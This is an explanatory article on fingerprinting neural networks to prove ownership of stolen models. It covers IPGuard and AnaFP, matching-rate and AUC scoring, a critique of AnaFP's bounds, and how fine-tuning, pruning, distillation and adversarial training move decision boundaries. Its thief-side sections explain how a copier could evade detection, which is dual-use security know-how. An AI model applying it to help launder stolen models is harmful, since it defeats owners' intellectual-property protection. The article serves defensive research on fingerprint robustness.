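# Performance-preserving modification attacks on model fingerprints: fine-tuning, pruning, distillation and adversarial training

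## What a model fingerprint is and what the thief tries to do

A model fingerprint is an input paired with the output that one particular trained model gives for it. The model's owner keeps a secret set of these pairs and later sends the inputs to any deployed model that looks like a stolen copy. If the outputs match often enough, the owner concludes that the deployed model derives from the original. This test doesn't require access to the deployed model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), which a thief who sells predictions over the internet will not hand over.

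Owners care because building a good model takes a lot of data, computing time and trial and error, while copying one takes very little. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes two cases from 2024 in which copies got out. An anonymous user posted miqu-1-70b, a proprietary language model that its developer had shared privately under early access, publicly on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. The makers of Llama3-V released it without crediting the model they had built it from, then withdrew it after outsiders used query-based fingerprinting to expose the link.

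Most published experiments use image classifiers, a simpler kind of model. In these experiments, the thief also alters the copy before deploying it, so that it stays accurate but gives different outputs on the owner's secret inputs.

### What a classifier computes

An image classifier takes a picture and picks one class from a fixed list. CIFAR-10, a dataset common in this literature, holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. For each picture the network produces one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $Z_1, \dots, Z_C$ into probabilities that sum to one:

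$$g_i(x) = \frac{e^{Z_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{Z_j(x)}}$$

The model predicts the class with the largest logit, which always has the largest probability. Suppose a three-class model gives a picture logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse. Softmax converts these to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the model predicts cat. The logit margin is the difference between the largest and second-largest logits, here 1.

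Now imagine changing the picture little by little until cat and dog tie for the top score. The picture has reached the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted class switches. A CIFAR-10 picture is a list of 3,072 numbers, so its decision boundary is a surface in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and nobody can draw it. An owner can still find points on it, by way of adversarial examples. These are inputs that someone has changed slightly so that the model misclassifies them. For a model $f$ and a picture $x$ with true label $y$, the usual recipe searches for the smallest change that flips the prediction:

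$$\min_{\hat{x}} \|x - \hat{x}\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\hat{x}) \neq y$$

Fingerprinting uses adversarial examples, which security researchers usually treat as a defect. Each example is an input with a small change fitted to one model's decision boundary, so a different model will usually still give the original label.

Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *IPGuard*, took a CIFAR-10 classifier with 91 per cent accuracy and found 100 points near its decision boundary. They then trained 50 more networks of the same architecture from different random starting weights. All 50 reached 91 or 92 per cent accuracy, but none gave the same label as the original on more than 9 of the 100 points. Fine-tuned, retrained or compressed versions of the original gave the same label on at least 71. A model's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to where it switches from one class to another, and both owners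 and thieves rely on this.

### The contest, move by move

The threat model, meaning the assumptions about who can do what, is nearly the same across recent papers. Geng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IrisFP*, have the owner move first. The owner trains the protected model $P$ and extracts $N$ fingerprints from it, each an input $x_i$ with the label $y_i$ that $P$ returns for it, and keeps them confidential. Next the adversary obtains a copy, modifies it, and sells access through an API (an interface that accepts queries and returns outputs without revealing the model). Finally the owner notices a suspect model $S$, sends it the fingerprint inputs and computes the matching rate:

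$$\alpha_S = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[S(x_i) = y_i\right]$$

The bracket is 1 when the suspect returns the expected label and 0 otherwise, so $\alpha_S$ is the share of fingerprints that match. The owner treats the suspect as pirated if $\alpha_S$ is at least a threshold $\theta$, and as independent otherwise.

Suppose an owner has 100 fingerprints and a threshold of 0.6. An untouched copy matches all 100. The thief modifies the copy, and it now matches only 55, so its matching rate of 0.55 falls below the threshold and the owner's test fails to flag it. Pushing 41 fingerprints over the decision boundary would have been enough. The owner could catch this copy by lowering the threshold to 0.5, but would then risk accusing an honest competitor whose model happens to agree on half the inputs. With the CIFAR-10 models of Cao and colleagues, the lower threshold would have accused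 no independent model, since none had a matching rate above 0.09. Other fingerprints leave a much narrower gap between stolen and independent models, and whether a model is judged stolen then depends on the choice of threshold.

Owners can also score the outputs differently. *LiteGuard* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trains a tiny verifier for each fingerprint. The verifier turns the suspect model's output into a confidence between 0 and 1, and the owner compares the average confidence with a threshold. *IrisFP* groups several related inputs, gives each group its own threshold, and measures the share of groups that match. The best cut-off for that share was between 0.45 and 0.50 on all three models the researchers examined.

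Much of a fingerprint's security depends on keeping its inputs secret, because a thief who knew them could hard-code different outputs. Papers differ in what else they assume the thief knows. Nasery and colleagues assume an adaptive attacker who has read the fingerprinting paper and can rerun its algorithm but does not know the owner's random choices. In the experiments of Cao and colleagues, the thief applies standard modifications that engineers use anyway, without targeting the fingerprints. A fingerprint that survives these modifications may not withstand an adaptive attacker.

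A match is also not proof of theft. Cao and colleagues treat it as a sign that the suspect is "potentially pirated", after which the owner would gather other evidence and perhaps sue. *FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds a trusted verifier, with whom the owner registers the model and its fingerprints under a timestamp before any dispute. The timestamp stops an accuser from inventing fingerprints afterwards, but a dishonest developer can still register, well in advance, inputs so easy that almost every model handles them alike, and then claim other people's work. Shao and colleagues tried this against three existing methods. With one of them, ModelDiff, on a dataset of dog pictures, the measured distance between the accuser's model and independent models fell from 0.131 to 0.093. Genuine copies averaged 0.108, so the independent models appeared closer to the accuser's model than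 the copies did.

### Robustness, uniqueness and how to score them

A useful fingerprint needs robustness, meaning that pirated models still match it after modification, and uniqueness, meaning that independent models, trained from scratch without access to the protected model, do not. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the AnaFP method, defines both properties over every possible model: each pirated model $P'$ satisfies $P'(x_i) = y_i$, and each independent model $I$ satisfies $I(x_i) \neq y_i$. Nobody can check infinitely many models, so researchers train a few dozen or a few hundred of each kind and count the matches. The two properties also conflict, because a fingerprint further from the decision boundary survives larger modifications but matches more independent models by accident.

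At a given threshold, the true-positive rate is the share of pirated models that the owner's test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of independent models that it flags. Suppose three pirated models have matching rates of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, and three independent models have 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.6 flags two of the pirated models and none of the independent ones. A threshold of 0.25 flags all three pirated models and one independent one. Plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every threshold gives the ROC curve, and the area under it is the AUC.

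AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen pirated model has a higher matching rate than a randomly chosen independent one. In the example, the pirated model has the higher rate in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is about 0.89. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 means perfect separation.

Most recent papers report AUC because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but one useful thing it doesn't show owners is the width of the gap between the lowest-scoring pirated model and the highest-scoring independent one. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Cao and colleagues, fingerprints from an older adversarial-example method ranked every pirated model above every independent one, for an AUC of 1.0, but the gap was only 0.06. IPGuard's own fingerprints also ranked them perfectly, with a gap of 0.62. A slightly harsher modification would close the first gap but leave the second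 large.

A fingerprint test can also lead an owner to accuse an honest competitor. When Yang and colleagues tested AnaFP on copies made by knowledge distillation, it flagged 80 per cent of them, the best result among seven methods, but it also flagged 22 per cent of the independent models. An owner who tested ten honest competitors at that setting would expect to accuse about two. To account for this risk, *Queries, Representation & Detection* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) reports the true-positive rate at a setting where the false-positive rate stays below 5 per cent. It also points out that fingerprinting, unlike watermarking, has no theoretical guarantee on false alarms. Any estimate of the false-alarm rate therefore depends on how well the test models represent the real ones.

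### Watermarks, and who can see what

Watermarking is the older answer to the same problem. *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), a survey of watermarks for image classifiers, describes it as embedding a message into a model that the owner can later extract with a secret key. The owner might train the network to give odd labels to a few abstract pictures, or adjust the weights to encode a string of bits. Both methods change the model, whereas a fingerprint is taken from a finished model without changing it.

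The difference matters in practice. Cao and colleagues cite a watermark that lowered an ImageNet classifier's accuracy by half a percentage point with only 20 embedded inputs, and note that an owner who cannot retrain an old model cannot watermark it either. Work on language models often also uses "fingerprint" for secret prompts that the owner has trained the model to answer in a fixed way, which are watermarks under the definitions here.

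Verification is white-box if the owner can inspect the suspect model's internals, such as its weights, and black-box if the owner can only send it queries. White-box verification is easier for the owner but less common, since, as *THEMIS* (2025) notes, a thief can redeploy the stolen model in encrypted form. Fingerprinting research mostly assumes that the owner has full access to the protected model and black-box access to the suspect. Godinot and colleagues divide black-box services into those that return only the predicted label, those that return the top few labels, and those that return full probabilities or logits. The matching rate needs only the label, so it works with all three.

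The thief's access matters at least as much. Some thieves take the weights through a leak, an insider or a break-in, and start from an exact copy. Others can only query the protected model, so they train a new network on its outputs, which is called model extraction. A copy made from stolen weights has the same decision boundary as the original until someone modifies it, while an extracted copy inherits only what the outputs convey. Godinot and colleagues argue that benchmarks should separate the two kinds of theft because they differ in how hard they are to detect and how much work the thief must do. Knowledge distillation has features of both. Lukas and colleagues class it as extraction because it trains a new network, but the attacker in their version has the original's weights.

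### What "performance-preserving" demands

Tests of fingerprints mostly use four techniques. Fine-tuning continues training the stolen network, which shifts its weights. Pruning removes weights or whole units that seem to contribute little. Knowledge distillation trains a new network to reproduce the stolen one's outputs. Adversarial training continues training the stolen network on a mix of ordinary images and adversarial examples, which directly attacks fingerprints made of such examples. A thief can also combine these techniques, for instance by pruning and then fine-tuning.

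A thief could defeat any fingerprint by scrambling the weights, but the resulting model would be useless. The modification must therefore be performance-preserving, meaning that the altered copy keeps its accuracy close to the original's. Researchers have not agreed on how close. Cao and colleagues prune their classifiers by increasing amounts and discard any version that loses more than 3 percentage points of accuracy. For watermark removal, *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (2022) adopts a limit of 5 per cent, following Lukas and colleagues, while *Neural Dehydration* (2023) still counts an attack as a success if the model keeps 90 per cent of its original utility. For a classifier that starts at 91 per cent accuracy, the lowest acceptable accuracy under these rules is 88, about 86 and about 82 per cent respectively.

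Some papers set no minimum accuracy for the altered model. Yang and colleagues describe their attacks on AnaFP as performance-preserving without stating a limit, and their pruned copies include networks that lost 90 per cent of their weights and were not retrained. Language models have no single accuracy figure, so Nasery and colleagues average the altered model's accuracy on four benchmarks, relative to the unaltered model.

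Besides keeping the model accurate, the thief must use fewer resources than honest training would take, or the theft makes no sense. Lukas and colleagues let their attacker hold labels for at most a third of the data, reasoning that anyone with more could train a model without stealing one. The watermark tests in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* allow the attacker one hour, roughly the time it takes to train the model from scratch. *RAFP* (2025) similarly assumes that someone who steals a language model can do ordinary post-training but nothing on the scale of the original training run. Cao and colleagues give the attacker more by fine-tuning their copies on the owner's own training data, which a real thief may not have.

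## Why accuracy can stay the same while the decision boundary moves

A classifier's test accuracy is the share of test images it labels correctly. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy describes its behaviour at 10,000 points in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Because those images are a fair sample of ordinary photographs, accuracy also predicts how the model will do on other photographs of the same kind. Most of the space consists of inputs that never occur among ordinary photographs, and accuracy doesn't predict how the model will label them. A fingerprint is one of these inputs. It may look like a photograph of a frog, but it contains a small change that no camera would have produced. A thief can therefore change the labels a stolen model gives to fingerprints, and customers who send ordinary photographs won't notice.

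*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes networks trained to separate two rings of points, one inside the other, on a flat sheet in three-dimensional space. There are no training data above or below the sheet, but the networks still assign a class to every point there, so the decision boundary continues into the empty space. The paper's drawings average 20 training runs and show a point more faintly where the runs disagreed about its class.

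Networks with the same accuracy can also have quite different boundaries. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on artificial data with two features, either of which separated the classes. A network could make one straight cut along the first feature or learn a pattern of alternating stripes along the second. When the classes lay very close together on the first feature, the network learned the stripes and made almost no use of the first feature. When the classes were slightly further apart, it switched abruptly to the straight cut. Test accuracy was 100 per cent in every case.

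The same group then moved the boundary of networks already trained on CIFAR-10. In one experiment they removed the fine detail from every training image and continued training a trained network on the blurred versions for a few epochs (passes through the training data). The network still scored 90.79 per cent on ordinary test images, about 3 points less than before. But changes to an image's fine detail had to be much larger than before to flip the network's predictions. A fingerprint that relied on fine detail would probably have gone back to its original label.

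In another experiment, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues replaced only 100 of the 50,000 training images with adversarial versions, kept the correct labels, and fine-tuned a network on the modified set. Accuracy was 90 per cent before and after. The boundary moved much further away from the 100 altered images in the direction of the old adversarial change, but moved far less around 1,000 unaltered images. A thief can therefore move the boundary with a few examples without losing accuracy, but mostly near those examples, and the thief doesn't know where the owner's fingerprints are.

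The boundary can lie close to an image in many directions. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found the direction in which the boundary was nearest, then the nearest boundary point in a perpendicular direction, and so on through 50 directions. The distance grew slowly, and in an ordinarily trained network the changes that crossed the boundary were still hard to see at the fiftieth direction. The training method affected the boundary's distance and curvature much more than the architecture or test accuracy did. This suggests that a thief could move the boundary more by using training methods unlike the owner's, while more of the same training may do little. That fits the results of Cao and colleagues, whose fine-tuned, retrained and compressed copies still matched at least 71 of 100 fingerprints.

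### How IPGuard places its points

IPGuard, which Cao and colleagues proposed in 2019, needs pictures that lie close to the decision boundary. Drawing random pictures until one lands there would take practically for ever, because the boundary occupies a negligible part of the space. IPGuard instead starts from a picture that the protected model assigns to some class $i$, picks another class $j$, and adjusts the picture step by step to reduce this quantity:

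$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(Z_i(x) - Z_j(x) + k\big) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\max_{t \neq i,j} Z_t(x) - Z_i(x)\big)$$

Here $Z$ stands for the logits, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ equals $s$ when $s$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The first term is zero when the logit of class $j$ is at least $k$ above that of class $i$. The second is zero when no third class has a larger logit than $i$. For the picture with logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse, with cat as class $i$, dog as class $j$ and $k = 0.5$, the first term is $2 - 1 + 0.5 = 1.5$ and the second is 0. The search stops when both terms are zero, which here means that dog's logit is at least 0.5 above cat's and horse's is no higher than cat's.

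The parameter $k$ is the smallest logit margin the owner will accept at a fingerprint. It indirectly sets the fingerprint's distance from the decision boundary, and therefore the balance between robustness and uniqueness.

A large $k$ endangers uniqueness because the boundaries of separately trained models often run close together. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that two models' boundaries tend to be closer to each other than to the data. In one of the directions measured for a simple logistic regression model, the boundary was about 4 units from the data but less than 1 unit from the boundaries of other models. A fingerprint that goes well past one model's boundary may easily cross other models' boundaries too. Geng and colleagues make the same objection to methods that improve robustness by pushing fingerprints deep into a class.

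Cao and colleagues measured the trade-off by raising $k$. Matching rates rose for both pirated and independent models, but they rose faster for pirated models at small $k$ and faster for independent models at large $k$. Each setting was scored with a measure called ARUC. At every threshold between 0 and 1, ARUC takes the share of pirated models flagged or the share of independent models cleared, whichever is smaller, and it averages these values over all thresholds. ARUC first rose with $k$ and then fell, except on ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, where it had not begun to fall at $k = 200$.

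IPGuard's best ARUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.94. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change to an input that flips a prediction, reached 0.95 but took about five and a half hours to make 100 fingerprints. IPGuard, which puts no limit on the size of the change, took 38 seconds.

An owner who wants to use IPGuard still has to choose $k$, and the published scores are little help. Cao and colleagues report each method at the setting that did best on the same suspect models they used for scoring, which an owner facing unknown suspects can't do. They also expected attackers to look for modifications that move the boundary a lot with little loss of accuracy, and suggested knowledge distillation as one. They wrote that a theoretical guarantee could end this contest between owners and attackers, but left it to later work.

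### AnaFP's two bounds

AnaFP (Yang et al., ICLR 2026) calculates how far past the decision boundary to place each fingerprint individually, whereas IPGuard uses the same $k$ for every point.

AnaFP begins with anchors, which are training images that the protected model $P$ classifies with a large logit margin (at least 8 on CIFAR-10). The reasoning is that other people's models will probably get such easy images right too. For an anchor $x^a$ with label $y$, the owner runs the Carlini-Wagner attack to find $\delta^*$, the smallest change that makes $P$ switch to another class. The point $q = x^a + \delta^*$ then lies on the boundary. The fingerprint continues in the same direction:

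$$x^* = x^a + \tau \delta^*, \qquad y^* = P(x^*)$$

The stretch factor $\tau$ controls the distance. At $\tau = 1$ the fingerprint is on the boundary, and at $\tau = 1.5$ it is half as far again from the anchor. Yang and colleagues derive a range for it:

$$1 + \frac{2\varepsilon}{c\,\|\delta^*\|} \;<\; \tau \;<\; \frac{m}{2L\,\|\delta^*\|}$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $\|\delta^*\|$ is the length of the smallest class-changing perturbation, in ordinary Euclidean distance.
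- $\varepsilon$ is the largest amount by which any logit of any pirated copy differs from the same logit of $P$ at the fingerprint $x^*$.
- $c$ is the steepness of $P$ at the boundary point $q$: how fast the logit of the new class pulls ahead of the logit of the original class, per unit of distance. Formally it is the length of the gradient of that difference.
- $m$ is the smallest logit margin with which any independent model gives the anchor its original label.
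- $L$ is the fastest rate at which the logits of any independent model change between the anchor and the fingerprint, again per unit of distance. Mathematicians call such a rate limit a Lipschitz constant.

The lower bound concerns robustness. Write $h(x)$ for the logit of $y^*$ minus the logit of $y$ in the protected model. In a pirated copy the logit of $y^*$ may be lower by up to $\varepsilon$ and the logit of $y$ higher by up to $\varepsilon$, so the copy still prefers $y^*$ to $y$ if $h(x^*) > 2\varepsilon$. At the boundary point $q$ the two classes tie, so $h(q) = 0$. The fingerprint lies $(\tau - 1)\|\delta^*\|$ beyond $q$. Because $\delta^*$ is the shortest route to the boundary, it meets the boundary at a right angle, which is the direction in which $h$ rises fastest. Its rate of increase there is $c$, which gives

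$$h(x^*) \approx (\tau - 1)\,c\,\|\delta^*\|$$

Requiring this to exceed $2\varepsilon$ and solving for $\tau$ produces the lower bound.

The upper bound on $\tau$ ensures uniqueness. The fingerprint is a distance $\tau\|\delta^*\|$ from the anchor, so an independent model's logit vector changes by at most $L\tau\|\delta^*\|$ between the two points. Each logit changes by at most the same amount, so the margin between the logit of $y$ and any rival's logit shrinks by at most twice that. The margin at the anchor is at least $m$, so at the fingerprint it is at least $m - 2L\tau\|\delta^*\|$. The independent model therefore keeps the original label whenever $\tau < m/(2L\|\delta^*\|)$.

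Multiplying the whole range by $\|\delta^*\|$ makes the trade-off easier to see. A suitable $\tau$ exists only if

$$\|\delta^*\| + \frac{2\varepsilon}{c} < \frac{m}{2L}$$

The right-hand side is how far the owner can move from the anchor before independent models might change their answer. This limit must cover the distance to the boundary, $\|\delta^*\|$, plus a safety margin against modification, $2\varepsilon/c$.

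### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose $\|\delta^*\| = 0.5$, $c = 8$, $\varepsilon = 1$, $m = 6$ and $L = 3$. The lower bound is

$$1 + \frac{2 \times 1}{8 \times 0.5} = 1.5$$

and the upper bound is

$$\frac{6}{2 \times 3 \times 0.5} = 2$$

Any $\tau$ between 1.5 and 2 works. AnaFP chooses the value farthest from both limits, here 1.75, which puts the fingerprint 0.875 from the anchor and 0.375 past the boundary. In the protected model, the new class leads the original class by about $0.75 \times 8 \times 0.5 = 3$ logits. Pirated copies can reduce that lead by at most 2, so they still predict the new class. In an independent model, the margin of the original class is at least $6 - 2 \times 3 \times 0.875 = 0.75$, so the model still predicts the original class.

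Suppose the thief modifies the copy more heavily and $\varepsilon$ rises to 2. The lower bound on $\tau$ is then also 2, the same as the upper bound, so no $\tau$ satisfies both. Any fingerprint far enough out to survive the thief's changes would be too far out to avoid implicating honest competitors. The owner has to drop this anchor and look for one with a steeper or nearer boundary, or one that independent models classify by a wider margin.

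Of the five quantities in the range, the thief controls only $\varepsilon$. The protected model determines $\|\delta^*\|$ and $c$, and other people's models determine $m$ and $L$. The thief therefore tries to raise $\varepsilon$ at the fingerprints without lowering accuracy on ordinary images, and experiments by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that this is possible.

A thief must raise $\varepsilon$ to escape a fingerprint that meets the bound, but raising it may not be enough. Adding 5 to every logit, for example, gives $\varepsilon = 5$ and leaves every prediction unchanged. To flip a label, the thief has to close the gap between two classes' logits. The formula covers the worst case, in which those two logits move by the full $\varepsilon$ in opposite directions.

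### Where the derivation is weak

The lower bound assumes that the new class's lead grows linearly beyond the boundary, but this is a first-order approximation that a real network may not follow. In the worked example, the approximation predicts a lead of 3 logits at the fingerprint. If the lead levelled off at 1.8 instead, a logit shift of 1 could reverse it, even with $\tau$ inside the permitted range.

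If the lead grew linearly in every direction around $q$, the boundary there would be flat. Paiton and colleagues found curvature at all the boundary points they measured, and more of it near adversarial examples, where fingerprints sit, than between pairs of test images. So the straight-line assumption is false in general, but neither group measured how much error it causes over the short distances that AnaFP uses.

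A more basic gap is that the proof compares only two classes. It shows that a pirated copy gives $y^*$ a higher logit than the original label $y$, but any of the other eight CIFAR-10 classes could have a higher logit still. Suppose the logits at a fingerprint are 9 for the new class $y^*$, 6 for the original class and 8.5 for a third. The new class leads the original by 3, which exceeds $2\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon = 1$, so the condition holds. But a copy can lower the new class to 8.2 and raise the third to 9 without exceeding the permitted shift. It then predicts the third class, and the fingerprint fails.

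The owner could avoid both the approximation and the neglected classes by measuring the logit margin of $P$ at $x^*$ directly. If the new class leads every other class by more than $2\varepsilon$, every copy within $\varepsilon$ keeps the label. The owner already has to run $P$ at $x^*$ to measure the logit shift, so the check would take almost no extra computation.

The upper bound, in contrast, is stricter than it needs to be. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved a similar result for defending classifiers against adversarial examples, with $\sqrt{2}$ where AnaFP has 2. If the logit vector can move only a certain distance, one logit can't fall by that full distance while another rises by it, because the combined movement would be too long. With $\sqrt{2}$, the upper bound in the worked example rises from 2 to about 2.83, and the range at $\varepsilon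 = 2$ is no longer empty. The bound also requires independent models to keep the original label, although uniqueness only requires that they don't give $y^*$.

Even the tighter version tends to underestimate how far an input can move before its prediction changes. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that, in an ordinarily trained network, the smallest perturbation that changed a prediction was about 1.8 times the distance their argument guaranteed, even with the rate of change measured around each input. Some anchors that AnaFP rejects would therefore have made good fingerprints.

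### From a guarantee to a rule of thumb

Practice departs most from the theory when the owner has to put numbers into the formula. The quantities $\varepsilon$, $m$ and $L$ are extremes over all possible pirated and independent models. Yang and colleagues estimate them from surrogate pools, small sets of models that the owner trains for this purpose. For CIFAR-10, the pirated pool had six copies made by fine-tuning and distillation, and the independent pool had six models, made by training each of two architectures from three random starts.

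The value of $\varepsilon$ also depends on $\tau$, because the owner measures the logit shift at the fingerprint, whose position depends on $\tau$. AnaFP therefore tries 500 evenly spaced values of $\tau$ between 1 and the upper bound, keeps those that satisfy the lower bound, and discards the anchor if none does.

Taking the most pessimistic value from each pool would match the theorem best, but it makes the range so narrow that few or no anchors qualify. Yang and colleagues therefore use quantiles. A setting of 0.1/0.9 takes a margin $m$ that about nine tenths of the independent surrogates exceed, and a rate $L$ that about nine tenths of them stay below. A setting of 0.5/0.5 takes the median of each. For $\varepsilon$ they always keep the largest value in the pirated pool, having found that this choice hardly affected the results. On CIFAR-10 the different settings gave these results:

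| Quantiles for $m$ / $L$ | Valid fingerprints | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 / 0.9 | 0 | none |
| 0.2 / 0.8 | 0 | none |
| 0.3 / 0.7 | 11 | 0.848 |
| 0.4 / 0.6 | 33 | 0.906 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 56 | 0.957 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 103 | 0.959 |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 228 | 0.951 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 428 | 0.938 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 1,158 | 0.896 |

No anchor produced a valid fingerprint under the two strictest settings, and even these are looser than the theorem, which allows no exceptions. Part of the reason may be that the upper bound is stricter than necessary. Still, the theorem describes fingerprints that the method couldn't find on CIFAR-10.

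Yang and colleagues used the medians for CIFAR-10 and for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. At the median, about half of the independent surrogates classify the anchor with a smaller margin than the formula assumes, and about half have logits that change faster than it assumes. The proof doesn't cover those models, so using the medians gives an owner a rule of thumb suggested by the theory, without a guarantee. The estimate of $L$ also departs from the definition, because Yang and colleagues measure the rate of change only from the anchor to the boundary point and leave out the stretch from there to the fingerprint.

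Judging by the AUC column, the number of fingerprints seems to matter about as much as how closely each follows the theory. Eleven relatively strict fingerprints did worse than 1,158 very loose ones, probably because one or two chance matches out of eleven change the matching rate a lot. The best results came from the middle of the table, and Yang and colleagues advise owners to loosen the quantiles step by step until they have between 20 and 100 valid fingerprints. This improves on IPGuard's $k$ because owners can follow the advice without testing on any suspect model.

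The permitted range for $\tau$ is still useful for filtering anchors. Yang and colleagues compared AnaFP with five variants that chose $\tau$ differently. Two that kept $\tau$ inside the range but close to one end did slightly worse than AnaFP. A variant that gave every fingerprint the same margin between the two most probable classes, much as IPGuard does with its logits, did worse than those two. The two worst variants set $\tau$ equal to one bound without checking the other, so they kept anchors that had no suitable $\tau$. The choice of anchor also had a large effect. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, anchors with a logit margin below 2.5 gave no valid fingerprints, those between 2.5 and 5 gave three, and those above 5 gave 57.

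### How Yang and colleagues tested AnaFP

The AnaFP experiments are the broadest recent comparison of the four kinds of modification. The protected models for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were ResNet-18s, which are standard 18-layer image networks. The model for MNIST was a simpler fully connected network, and the model for PROTEINS, a dataset of protein structures, was a graph neural network.

They attacked each protected model in seven ways:

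- Fine-tuning ran for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10.
- Pruning deleted between 10 and 90 per cent of the weights, in steps of 10, with no retraining afterwards.
- Adversarial training also ran for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10.
- Knowledge distillation trained a new network of the same or a different architecture, for 600 epochs on CIFAR-10.
- Noise followed by fine-tuning added random noise to every weight, in proportion to the spread of the weights in its layer, before the training continued.
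- Pruning followed by fine-tuning deleted 30, 60 or 90 per cent of the weights first.
- Pruning followed by distillation used the pruned network as the teacher.

Each type of attack produced 20 copies from different random seeds. The paper's description of the test set lists six types and 120 pirated models, but the results tables include a seventh type, pruning followed by distillation. The test set also included 120 independent models, which for the CIFAR datasets came from ten architectures. None of the test models had been in the surrogate pools. The pools did contain other fine-tuned and distilled copies, so AnaFP had examples of those two kinds of attack, but not of pruning, adversarial training or added noise.

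Six other fingerprinting methods were tested on the same models. IPGuard and MarginFinger use points at a chosen distance from the decision boundary, which MarginFinger produces with a trained generator. UAP uses a single perturbation that changes the model's predictions on many images. ADV-TRA follows a path of adversarial examples across several boundaries, and AKH uses ordinary images that the protected model misclassifies. GMFIP trains a generator to produce fingerprints without relying on adversarial examples.

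Yang and colleagues ran every experiment five times and averaged the results. Across all attacks, AnaFP reached an AUC of 0.957 on CIFAR-10, 0.893 on CIFAR-100, 0.963 on MNIST and 0.926 on PROTEINS, compared with 0.878, 0.850, 0.906 and 0.854 for the best rival on each dataset. The results differed widely between attacks. On CIFAR-10, AnaFP separated pruned copies from independent models perfectly, but its AUC was only 0.689 when the thief pruned and then distilled the model.

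IPGuard scored 0.715 on CIFAR-10 in this comparison, although it had ranked every pirated CIFAR-10 model above every independent one in tests by Cao and colleagues. Part of the difference comes from distillation and adversarial training, which Cao and colleagues had not tried.

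## Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a stolen network means carrying on with its training. The thief starts from the owner's weights $W$, shows the network a batch of labelled images, and computes the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct labels low probabilities. Each weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$W' = W - \eta \frac{\partial \mathrm{Loss}}{\partial W}$$

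The learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size, and the thief repeats the step with new batches. This is the same gradient descent that trained the original model, so the thief needs no special tools.

### The thief's choices

The thief chooses the fine-tuning data, the learning rate and the number of epochs. In the AnaFP tests, Yang and colleagues trained the protected CIFAR-10 model for 600 epochs, with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell gradually. They fine-tuned the copies for 200 more epochs, starting at 0.01. With batches of 128 images, as in the original training, that is about 78,000 further updates. This uses about a third as much computing as the original training, which is a lot for a thief who stole the model to save money.

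The thief also chooses which layers to change. The final layer of a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 turns 512 features into ten logits, using 5,130 of the network's roughly 11 million parameters. Updating only that layer shifts the decision boundaries but leaves the features unchanged, while updating every layer changes both. A more drastic option is to reset the final layer to random values and retrain it, so that the copy has to relearn its boundaries from the features it inherited.

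### Why the boundary usually moves little

The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class $y$. Its gradient with respect to each logit is simply the network's error on that class:

$$\frac{\partial \mathrm{Loss}}{\partial Z_i} = p_i - \mathbf{1}[i = y]$$

The picture with logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse had a cat probability of 0.67, so if it does show a cat, the error on that class is about $-0.33$. If the logits were 10, 1 and 0, the probability would be 0.9998 and the error about $-0.00017$, some 2,000 times smaller. The picture's contribution to the weight update shrinks in proportion.

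The effect on a fingerprint $x^*$ follows from the same errors. To a first approximation, one step on one training picture $x$ changes the fingerprint's logit for class $k$ by

$$\Delta Z_k(x^*) \approx -\eta \sum_i \big(p_i - \mathbf{1}[i=y]\big)\; \frac{\partial Z_k(x^*)}{\partial W} \cdot \frac{\partial Z_i(x)}{\partial W}$$

The last product is large when the training picture and the fingerprint depend on the same weights in similar ways. The sum of these changes over all the steps is the logit shift that AnaFP's formula limits to $\varepsilon$. After long training, a network gives the correct label a probability close to 1 for most of its training pictures, so the errors are tiny and further training on the same pictures moves the logits slowly. This is probably why the copies that Cao and colleagues fine-tuned on the owner's data kept most of their matches.

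A thief who wants a larger shift can increase the errors by training on unfamiliar pictures or new labels, or use a higher learning rate to enlarge the updates from whatever errors remain. Resetting the final layer has a stronger effect because all ten probabilities start near 0.1, so the error on the correct class is around $-0.9$ for every picture. If the thief updates all the layers, these large errors also change the features.

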